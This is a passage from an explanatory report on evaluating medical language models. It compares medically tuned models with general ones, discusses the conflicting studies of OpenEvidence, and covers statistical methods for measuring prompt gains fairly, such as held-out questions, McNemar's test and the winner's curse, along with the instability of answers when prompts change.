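The extended version adds three medical models and eight sets of questions about clinical notes, such as whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for. These tasks are closer to hospital work than exam questions are, but the medical models did no better on them. With three examples in the prompt, they won 8 of 30 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17.

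Without examples in the prompt, the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model on seven of the eight sets of notes, and Med42-v1-70B did so on six, with leads of around 20 points on some sets. But both were built from a version of Llama 2 that Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions, so the base model may not have produced usable answers without examples. On the three sets with notes short enough to leave room for examples, Clinical-Camel lost twice and tied once, while Med42-v1 still won twice and tied once.

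A medical model could still be a better starting point for a hospital that wants to train a model for its own task. To test this, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on training questions for each task and compared them again. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. On exam-style questions, the medical models now won 53.8% of the comparisons and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

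Both kinds of model did well on the clinical notes after this training, so training on the task itself helped a great deal, while earlier training on medical articles added almost nothing. On the exam questions, medical models built on Llama 3 also beat their general counterparts less often than those built on the older Llama 2. One likely reason is that general models were already trained on much of the same material, since common training datasets include PubMed articles.

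By contrast, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that open medical models beat general models of the same size on every reasoning dataset it tested. One example is Clinical-Camel-70B beating Llama-2-70B, but Jeong and colleagues could reverse the result for that pair by changing the prompt. The finding is therefore weak evidence for tuning unless both models had prompts that suited them.

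### Newer models, and the effect of size

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released better ones. Warner and colleagues compared 61 models, including six recent medical ones. The table shows four of the medical models with their general counterparts. The win rate is how often a model beats the others in the study, averaged over 19 benchmarks that a program can mark. Most names include the model's size in billions of weights.

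| General model | Medically tuned version | General model's win rate | Tuned version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan M3 235B | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Tuning helped in three of the four pairs, though the AntAngelMed result is uncertain. Another table in the paper lists Ling Flash at 48.7% and AntAngelMed at 48.9%, which would make the gain negligible.

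Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark rather than searching for the best one for each model, so some of the gains could still come from the prompt. But nobody had picked these prompts to suit the medical models, and the team's flexible grader should have prevented many of the formatting losses that Jeong and colleagues saw. The results are reasonable evidence that tuning can modestly improve a recent model.

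Among the Gemma models, size raised the win rate more than medical tuning did. Tuning raised it by 5.7 points for the 4B model and 4.1 points for the 27B model, while moving from the 4B to the 27B model without medical tuning raised it by 14 points. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general reasoning model, had a win rate of 48.3%, which is 16 points higher than Gemma 3 4B's and almost as high as MedGemma 27B's.

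Baichuan-M2, another medical model, scored 55.2%, compared with 50.0% for its base model, Qwen2.5 32B. But its developers had also trained it to reason at length, which the base model doesn't do, and Qwen3 30B, a general reasoning model of similar size, scored 55.9%. Baichuan's medical models did beat general models on open-ended tasks, where other language models marked the answers. Baichuan-M2 scored 47.6% to Qwen3 30B's 41.3%, and Baichuan M3 scored 56.8% to Qwen3 235B's 51.6%. Exam-style questions may therefore fail to measure some of the benefits of medical tuning.

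In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) also used open-ended questions, but their main result favours general models. They collected 2,756 cases from English and Chinese medical websites and turned verified doctors' replies into lists of points that a good answer should include or avoid. They tested 38 models on the cases without showing them solved examples. GPT-4.1 checked the answers against the lists, giving more weight to important points. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%.

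Yan and colleagues' scores don't fully support their conclusion that general-purpose models consistently outperform medical ones. Baichuan M3, a medical model, scored well above several leading general models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). Yan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's 13.6-point lead over Baichuan M3 mainly to size and broader training data, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of medical tuning.

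They also argue that tuning makes small models more efficient, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. But both scores are very low, and Qwen3-14B, a general model about half the size of MedGemma, scored 15.4%. The study didn't include MedGemma's base model, Gemma 3 27B, so its results don't show whether tuning helped or hurt MedGemma.

*HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of decision support for HIV care, found that medical models other than MedGemma did no better than general ones. The paper suggests that training on a narrow range of medical text can make a model less flexible with open-ended questions. That may be true of older medical models, but the Baichuan results show that medical training doesn't have to have this effect.

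### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Doctors usually use a specialised AI product rather than a medical model on its own. OpenEvidence, one of the best known, answers clinical questions using the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it, according to Spichak's news article for the medical publisher JMIR. Two studies comparing OpenEvidence with leading general models reached opposite conclusions.

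The earlier study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), came from a team at the New York hospital system NYU Langone and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It compared OpenEvidence and the AI tool of UpToDate, a long-established reference work for doctors, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate's tool 88.4%. In August 2025, OpenEvidence had announced a perfect score on the USMLE.

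The gap was larger on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, which a grader marks against a fixed list of criteria. Among the general models, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the specialised tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also did better on real questions from clinicians. On those, the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

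A referee found "fundamental flaws" in the design, evaluation and conclusions of the study's first submitted version, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). The referee thought the basic observation, that general models score highly on standard benchmarks, might still be right.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, such as whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. They recruited 149 practising US physicians and gave them questions from their own specialties. Each physician saw two answers side by side, without knowing which systems had written them, and judged which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease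 of checking and completeness.

OpenEvidence came first on all five. On accuracy, its share of wins minus its share of losses was 24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Ties were common. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 15% of the time, and the two about equal 40% of the time.

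| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | a hospital's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians who rated the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method of rating | each answer separately, on a four-point scale | two answers side by side |
| Who ran the study | researchers at NYU Langone | university researchers, with OpenEvidence running the survey and paying the raters |
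| Result | general models ahead | OpenEvidence ahead |

Both studies took their real questions from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may bring different questions to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence, and they may have learned which questions each one answers well. But the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench and still disagreed. On 187 HealthBench questions, the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study again preferred OpenEvidence, although its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. The grading method probably matters too, because an answer can cover most of the points on a fixed list and still be less useful to a specialist than one that covers fewer.

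Using physicians as judges has its own problems. Two physicians who judged the same pair of answers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged quality of sources from the text alone, yet this was where OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points. A separate group who saw the citations gave OpenEvidence an even larger lead.

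OpenEvidence's involvement is a reason for caution, though the study's design limits how much it could have affected the result. The company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the respondents. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers. However, only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

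The prompts are a more serious problem for the comparison. The general models could search the web, but Feng and colleagues gave them each question with little further instruction, while OpenEvidence had already adapted its whole product to questions from doctors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tuned to each general model might have improved its answers, and that the results don't show the most these models can do.

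GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its poor result on accuracy disappeared in the few cases where its answer was longer. A prompt asking for fuller answers might therefore have helped it considerably. But length doesn't explain all of OpenEvidence's lead, since physicians rated it more accurate even when its answer was shorter.

Feng and colleagues have good evidence that doctors prefer OpenEvidence to a plainly prompted general model for the questions they usually bring to it. That matters to a hospital choosing a product, but it doesn't show that medical tuning is the reason. OpenEvidence combines a model with its own instructions and its own way of finding sources, and neither study tested these parts separately. Spichak reports a lack of real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

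### Where medical tuning still pays

A better general model often helps more than medical tuning, as the Qwen3 results show. A developer may spend months on a medical version only to find that a newer general model already matches it. Training on more medical text may also be the wrong remedy. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of several leading models. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts were rare, while between 35% and 48% of the failures came from ignoring details about the patient or not working them into the advice.

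The best argument for tuning is that none of these studies tried it on the strongest general models. Their owners keep the weights private, so researchers compare them with medical models built from weaker ones. In the pairs that Warner and colleagues could compare directly, tuning usually helped, and they expect that tuning the best general models would raise scores further. Jeong and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they mostly tested further training on public medical text, which is only one kind of tuning.

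Tuning is most attractive when a hospital must run a model on its own computers, for example because it can't send patient records to an outside company. That usually means a smaller model, and MedGemma 4B improved more over its base than MedGemma 27B did. Tuning can also lower costs. Baichuan M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than Qwen3 235B Thinking because it wrote less reasoning before answering. But the hospital could also run a general model on its own computers, so it should compare MedGemma with Qwen3 as well as with Gemma.

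For a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples, a model trained on the task itself can do better than either a general model or a broadly medical one. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* reports a 2024 test of finding disease names in text. GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false names, while the best existing system scored 90.0. Newer general models may have narrowed this gap.

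It is less clear whether tuning helps with medical images. Jeong and colleagues tested two medical models that can read images, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo. With three examples in the prompt, these won 1 of 16 comparisons with their base models, tied 13 and lost 2, but most of the image sets had only 25 test questions. After fine-tuning on the task, Med-Flamingo beat its base by 3.5 points on pathology images. Both models are too old to show whether tuning would help a current one, though general models do have room to improve. In the main results of *Radiology's Last Exam*, GPT-5 was the best AI model but diagnosed only 30% of the cases correctly, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists.

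A specialised product can also offer better sources, including journals and guidelines that a general model's web search can't open without a licence. OpenEvidence's large lead on quality of sources is consistent with this, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it. Finding documents and putting them in the prompt is a form of elicitation rather than tuning, and it can also help general models. When Yan and colleagues let models consult medical sources on cases from January 2026, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. To find out how much of OpenEvidence's lead comes from its sources, researchers would have to give the general models the same documents and repeat the comparison.

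## How can a gain from prompting be measured fairly?

A better prompt is only one possible reason for a higher score. The developer may have updated the model, one team may have searched harder than another, or the new prompt may have got lucky with the test questions. Of Medprompt's 8.8-point rise on MedQA, for example, about 2.5 points probably came from a newer version of GPT-4. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations in five steps:

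1. Fix the exact version of the model and use it for every prompt.
2. Develop the prompts on separate questions that won't count towards the result.
3. Give every model in the comparison its own search for a good prompt, with the same effort.
4. Score each model's final prompt once, on held-out questions that nobody looked at during development.
5. Report what each prompt costs to run.

Published studies often leave out the details a reader would need to check whether a gain from prompting was measured fairly. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 41.1% included their full prompts, and 22.8% reported how many times the model was asked each question.

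Equal effort means the same number of candidate prompts and development questions for each model, but not the same final prompt. Jeong and colleagues largely met this condition in their comparison of medical and general models. General models also differ from one another in the prompts that suit them. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), an automatic search produced a prompt that worked very well on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a handwritten step-by-step prompt did better on both benchmarks. (The printed scores, such as 61.11% and 94.44%, are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests very small test sets.)

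### Medprompt's held-out questions

Medprompt is a good example of the fourth step. Before they began, Nori and colleagues randomly set aside 20% of each benchmark and didn't look at those questions until the method was final. They were worried about overfitting, which happens when repeated adjustments fit a prompt to the quirks of particular questions. In the extreme case, a prompt that listed the test questions with their answers would score 100% on those questions and be useless on any others.

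Averaged over nine benchmarks, Medprompt scored 90.6% on the questions the team had worked with and 91.3% on the held-out questions. It scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine benchmarks. Severe overfitting of the prompt should have made the held-out score clearly lower.

The check couldn't have detected slight overfitting, because some of the held-out sets were tiny. One-fifth of a 100-question MMLU subject is 20 questions, so each answer moves that subject's score by five points. The held-out average was 0.7 points higher than the other average, but by a rough calculation that difference is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. The true held-out score could therefore be almost two points lower than the other score.

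Held-out questions also can't rule out contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. If GPT-4 had read MedQA during training, it would have seen the questions on both sides of the random split. Nori and colleagues tested for memorised questions in their earlier work and found no sign of them, but they acknowledge that such tests can't prove a model hasn't seen the data. Contamination is a bigger problem for the score than for the gain, because the same model answers under both prompts. It could still distort the gain if one prompt were better at bringing out memorised answers.

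### How far luck can move a score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions an examiner could have asked. With a different selection of equally hard questions, the same model and prompt would score slightly higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

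standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Medprompt answered 90.2% of 1,273 questions correctly on MedQA, so its standard error is √(0.902 × 0.098/1,273), or 0.83 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.6 points either way, and a 95% interval from 88.6% to 91.8%. Intervals calculated this way are meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

Standard errors help to separate the solid results in the Medprompt paper from the weak ones. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Medprompt led Med-PaLM 2 by 3.7 points on MedQA, which is 2.9 times the standard error of that difference and hard to attribute to chance. On PubMedQA it led by 82.0% to 81.8%, a difference of one question out of 500, so that result is a tie. The expanded version of Medprompt gained another 0.4 points on MedQA,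 or about five questions, which is too few to show that the additional computing helped.

The simple formula can make a score look more certain than it is. It treats every question as independent, but some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this in one reading test, the standard error was three times as large. A medical benchmark with several questions about each patient's notes could have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

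Some of the variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another run. Researchers can reduce this part by running every question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and six runs by five-ninths. More runs could never cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the rest depends on which questions are in the benchmark. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of the same prompting method's score, whereas Medprompt's vote is a different method that may have a different true score.

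### Comparing two prompts question by question

Suppose a researcher tests an old prompt and a new one on the 1,273 MedQA questions, using the same model. The model answers 86.0% correctly with the old prompt (95% interval 84.1% to 87.9%) and 88.4% with the new one (86.6% to 90.1%), a gain of 2.4 points. Because the intervals overlap, the researcher might conclude that the gain could easily be luck.

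That would be a mistake, because both prompts faced the same questions. The individual answers (invented here) contain much more information than the totals:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 1,065 | 30 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 60 | 118 |

On 1,183 questions, both prompts were right or both were wrong. These questions don't show which prompt is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 90. Of these, the new prompt alone was right on 60 and the old prompt alone on 30. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 90 would be equally likely to favor either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

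*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test, which calculates this coin-toss probability directly. A common approximation appears in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

In the example, this is 29²/90, or 9.3. Researchers usually require a value above 3.84, which equally good prompts would exceed about 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the same pairs of answers, is 0.9 to 3.8 points.

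The number of changed answers matters as well as the size of the gain. If the new prompt had fixed 150 answers and broken 120, the gain would still be 2.4 points, but χ² would be only 3.1. When that many answers change in both directions, a surplus of 30 fixes is not so unusual by chance.

The same reasoning shows how large a benchmark needs to be. If a new prompt changes the result on about 7% of questions, as in the example, MedQA is large enough to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of about two points. Detecting a one-point gain with the same probability would take roughly 5,500 questions. Under different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

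McNemar's test requires the result for every question, but many papers publish only the totals. Readers of those papers must use a cruder comparison of two separate scores, which can miss a real gain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach from two models to several.

### Reporting the best of many prompts

Researchers usually try more than two prompts. If they try ten and report the highest score, they will tend to pick a prompt that scored well partly by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

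If ten prompts have the same true accuracy and the random errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. For a model that gets 90% right on a benchmark as large as MedQA, that is an apparent gain of about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone.

The inflation is smaller when all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, as they usually are, because an easy set of questions raises all ten scores without favouring one. If the correlation between the prompts' scores is r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 0.6 points in this example.

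The winner's curse also explains why search effort has to be equal. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two systems, A and B, whose prompts were all equally good. Both answered the same 500 questions. B always reported the best of three prompts, while A tried between three and fifty:

| Prompts tried by A | Inflation of A's best score | How often A appeared to beat B |
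|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76.4% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94.0% |

A wasn't better than B in any of these runs. A developer who tries fifty prompts on its own model and three on a competitor's will therefore almost always seem to have the better model, even if the models are equally good and nobody intends to cheat.

Zhang and colleagues also ran real prompt searches with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. They report that the winning prompt's score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. These figures probably overstate the inflation, because they compare the winner's score with a weighted average over all the prompts that survived the search. The weights are nearly equal, so this average is close to the score of a typical surviving prompt, and the winner may really have been better than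 that. For a more direct estimate, they also repeatedly chose the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Those held-out scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's original score.

When researchers keep the prompt that scores best on a set of questions, its score on those questions is inflated by a fairly predictable amount. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) had models rewrite their own prompts and kept whichever of several versions scored best on a set of 8 to 256 questions. The measured inflation was about as large as the noise in the scores implied. Using more questions to choose the prompt therefore reduces the inflation, and scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes it, as long as the researchers don't choose again after seeing the result.

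Public rankings have the same weakness, since the model at the top is the best of many. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks, none of them medical, were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On 12 of them, the data couldn't distinguish the leader from at least one other model. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

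### Six models and five ways of asking

A team at Stanford University has tested how much these choices matter on HELM, a public ranking introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). HELM tests many models under the same conditions, usually with the same simple prompt. This is reasonable because a model that needs a special prompt to work well is less useful to ordinary people. But the ranking then depends on how well each model responds to that one prompt.

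Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, combined HELM with DSPy, a software framework that treats a prompt as a set of adjustable parts and can search for better ones automatically. They compared five ways of asking:

- HELM's own prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning
- the same instruction in DSPy's template
- DSPy's template with a request for chain of thought
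- chain of thought with up to three solved examples, chosen by trying 16 random combinations
- chain of thought with both the examples and the wording of the instruction chosen by a more guided search of 13 trials

The searches used only training and validation questions, and HELM's software graded the final answers on the test questions. The six models, which date from May 2024 to August 2025, were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, o3-mini (the only reasoning model), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 4B.

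With the best of the five methods for each model, the average score was about six points higher than with HELM's prompt. Aali and colleagues picked the best method by its test scores, so the winner's curse slightly inflates this figure. Without this selection, the average scores across all models and benchmarks were 60.5% for HELM's prompt, 61.4% for DSPy's template, 66.2% for chain of thought and 66.3% for the two searches. Nearly all of the gain came from asking the model to reason, and the searches added almost nothing on average.

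The gain varied a lot between benchmarks. The last four in this table are medical:

| Benchmark | Test questions | Average score with HELM's prompt | Average gain from chain of thought | o3-mini's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 1,000 | 65.2% | +7.0 | −0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 446 | 48.0% | +9.5 | +8.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,000 | 83.3% | +4.7 | +4.0 |
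| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 1,000 | 17.6% | +10.0 | +0.2 |
| Medec (errors in medical notes) | 597 | 59.0% | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| HeadQA (health exam questions) | 1,000 | 86.9% | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| MedBullets (licensing-exam questions) | 308 | 63.8% | +5.3 | +0.3 |

o3-mini gained less than one point on each medical benchmark, as one would expect of a reasoning model. On GPQA, DSPy's plain template, which doesn't use chain of thought, had already raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6%, so chain of thought didn't cause the large gain there. Some feature of HELM's prompt format probably lowered the model's original score.

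Chain of thought was also the best value. It added 164 tokens to each prompt, while the two searched prompts added more than 1,700 because they included solved examples. The searches themselves cost under $10 each. But Aali and colleagues limited answers to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. With longer answers, chain of thought might have helped more, but it would also have cost more.

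An automatic search can make a prompt worse. On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 56.5% with the prompt from the guided search, compared with 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with simple chain of thought. The search had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, so it may well have picked a prompt that did well in validation by chance.

Two of the data splits also look odd. MedBullets had 246 training and 62 validation questions, a total of 308, which is exactly the size of its test set. GPQA had 448 training and validation questions in total and 446 test questions. The similar sizes could mean that some test questions also appeared in the training or validation data, although Aali and colleagues state that the searches never used test questions. Overlap would not change the main finding, because simple chain of thought used no examples and no search.

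The team pooled the results from all the models and benchmarks and confirmed with McNemar's test that chain of thought and both searches beat HELM's prompt. The pooled test counts each question once for every model, although a hard question tends to be hard for all six. This makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is, but a gain of nearly six points over more than 5,000 different questions is unlikely to be luck.

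### Did Claude overtake o3-mini?

Giving each model its best prompt changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, for example, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% when each model had its best prompt.

Claude's gain of 14.3 points on 1,000 questions is real, at about seven times the standard error of the difference, while o3-mini's gain of 0.7 points is within the noise. The better prompts therefore eliminated o3-mini's 13-point lead.

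But Claude's new lead is only six questions, so it is fair to call the two models tied. A crude comparison of two separate scores gives the lead a margin of error of about 4.2 points either way. A paired test probably wouldn't find the lead significant either. To pass McNemar's test with a lead of six questions, Claude would have to be right on six that o3-mini got wrong, and o3-mini right on none that Claude got wrong, which is very unlikely for two different models that each fail almost two-thirds of the questions. Which model leads also depends on the method. Claude was ahead with chain of thought and with the guided search, but o3-mini was ahead by 34.7% to 34.1% with the random search.

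Some of the other reversals are no stronger. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini's lead of 0.8 points turned into a 2.2-point lead for Claude, but either lead could be noise. The reversal on GSM8K is more convincing. Gemini led GPT-4o by 2.9 points with HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o led by 6.5 points when both had their best prompts, which is more than four times the standard error of that lead.

For a regulator or a hospital, the disappearance of o3-mini's lead over Claude matters more than the models' exact order. Anyone relying on HELM's prompt would have thought o3-mini far better at medical calculations.

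### Newer models still gain from a search

Developers have since replaced all six models with stronger ones, most of which reason by default. Prompt searches still produced a large gain for such models in a later medical test, although the o3-mini results might suggest that these searches no longer matter.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, on Medec, a benchmark in which the model decides whether a short medical text contains a mistake. In one text, a patient has an overactive enzyme that points to gout, but the diagnosis given is homocystinuria, an unrelated disorder. The team started with the benchmark's standard prompt and revised it with GEPA, a search method in which a model analyses the mistakes made with one prompt and writes a better one.

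| Test set | Texts | GPT-5 with the standard prompt | GPT-5 with the searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes based on exam questions | 597 | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| Real hospital notes with added errors | 328 | 57.6% | 72.9% |
| Both | 925 | 66.9% | 78.5% |

This experiment follows most of the procedure. The team named the exact model version, searched for prompts on separate exam-based notes and used the two test sets only for the final scores. They tested only one searched prompt for GPT-5 on those sets, so its gain doesn't come from choosing the best of several test scores. Both gains are about four times their standard errors. The hospital notes are also a good check against contamination, because they aren't public and GPT-5 is unlikely to have seen them in training. The gain was larger on these notes, even though the search hadn't used them.

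Aali and colleagues had found little improvement on Medec and suggested that the models lacked the necessary medical knowledge, but the GPT-5 result points to another explanation. With the standard prompt, models raised too many false alarms. Qwen3-32B, for instance, reported an error in 76.2% of the correct exam-based notes. GPT-5's searched prompt told it not to replace one acceptable treatment with another, and false alarms fell sharply, though the model missed slightly more real errors. Much of the gain thus came from a clearer definition of an error. The new prompt also contained some medical facts, such as the usual cause of one kind of heart infection, so it did more than bring out what the model already knew.

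The study doesn't show that GPT-5 is the best model for the task, because Myles and colleagues tested Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the standard prompt. With that prompt, Grok 4 and GPT-5 effectively tied, at 67.4% and 66.9%. GPT-5's 11-point lead over Grok 4 after the prompt search could disappear if a search were also run for Grok 4.

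## How stable are scores when the prompt changes?

A prompt search changes the prompt to raise the score, but prompts also vary in ordinary use. One doctor writes "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction", a patient makes typing errors, and a tester lists the same four options in a different order. None of this changes the right answer, so ideally it wouldn't change the model's answer either.

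A model can answer the same question differently because of:

- the wording of the question or the instructions
- the order of the answer options
- the solved examples or background text in the prompt
- chance, since models normally choose each word partly at random

Chance makes the other three harder to measure. A tester who runs a question once under each of two prompts can't tell whether a changed answer came from the prompt or from chance. Testers can address this by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, or by repeating every prompt. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a test with four orders of the answer options for each question and five runs per order. Even if order had no effect, the averages for the four orders would differ a little by chance. Because each average covers five runs, the expected variance from chance is one-fifth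 of the variance between identical runs. The researchers subtract this from the variance between the averages and attribute the rest to order. They applied this method to models' stated confidence, but the same calculation works for accuracy.

### The same score with different answers

A stable score doesn't guarantee stable answers. In this invented example, a model answers five questions under three prompts with the same meaning and scores 60% each time:

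| Question | Correct answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | B |
| 3 | B | B | D | B |
| 4 | D | A | D | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | C |
| **Score** | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Researchers have several measures for what the score hides:

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate between two prompts | questions whose answer changes from prompt 1 to prompt 2 | 60% |
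| Flip rate across all prompts | questions whose answer changes at least once | 80% |
| Sensitivity | answers under prompts 2 and 3 that differ from the answer under prompt 1 | 50% |
| Consistency | questions with the same answer every time | 20% |
| Worst-case instability | questions that are right under one prompt and wrong under another | 60% |
| Worst prompt score | the lowest of the three total scores | 60% |
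| Worst-of-3 score | questions that are right under all three prompts | 20% |

The last two rows both describe a "worst case", but they differ by 40 points. The worst prompt score is the model's score when someone uses the least suitable prompt for every question. The worst-of-k score is the share of questions the model answers correctly with all k prompts.

Some of these measures depend heavily on the number of prompts. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right each time, it will be right all ten times on only 35% of questions, so a worst-of-10 score can't be compared with a worst-of-3 score. The flip rate across all prompts has the same problem. *Maya a1* (2026) also notes that ambiguous questions produce some flips whatever the model, so it compares models only on identical questions.

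Position bias measures whether a model favours certain letters:

position bias = ¼ Σ |pᵢ − cᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are letter i, and cᵢ is the share of questions for which letter i is correct. The formula averages the gaps between the two shares across A, B, C and D. A score of zero means the model picks each letter as often as that letter is correct. It could still be picking them on the wrong questions, so a low position bias doesn't rule out a high flip rate.

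### Ten prompts for MedGemma

In March 2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* reported some of the most alarming results on prompt changes in medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested ten prompts on the 4B version of MedGemma, using all 4,183 MedMCQA development questions and a temperature of zero. The five main prompts gave these results:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of answers that were "A" |
|---|---|---|
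| Direct question, asking for one letter | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options with no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Chain of thought | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three solved examples with chain of thought | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three solved examples | 35.7% | 76.0% |

The correct answer is A on 32.2% of these questions. A program that always answered A would therefore come within 3.5 points of MedGemma with three solved examples. By the formula above, position bias rises from 0.07 with the direct prompt to 0.22 with the examples. (The paper gives 0.14 and 0.47, which don't match its own formula, but the increase is clear either way.)

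Reordering the options seemed to hurt performance even more. The average flip rate was 59.1%, and accuracy fell to 20.2% when every option shifted by one letter. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model often chooses an option by its position rather than its content, and that such a system would give clinicians no reliable signal.

The best result came from taking the answer letter with the highest token probability, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, without generating any text. This raised accuracy to 51.8%. The larger MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% with the same method on 1,000 of the questions.

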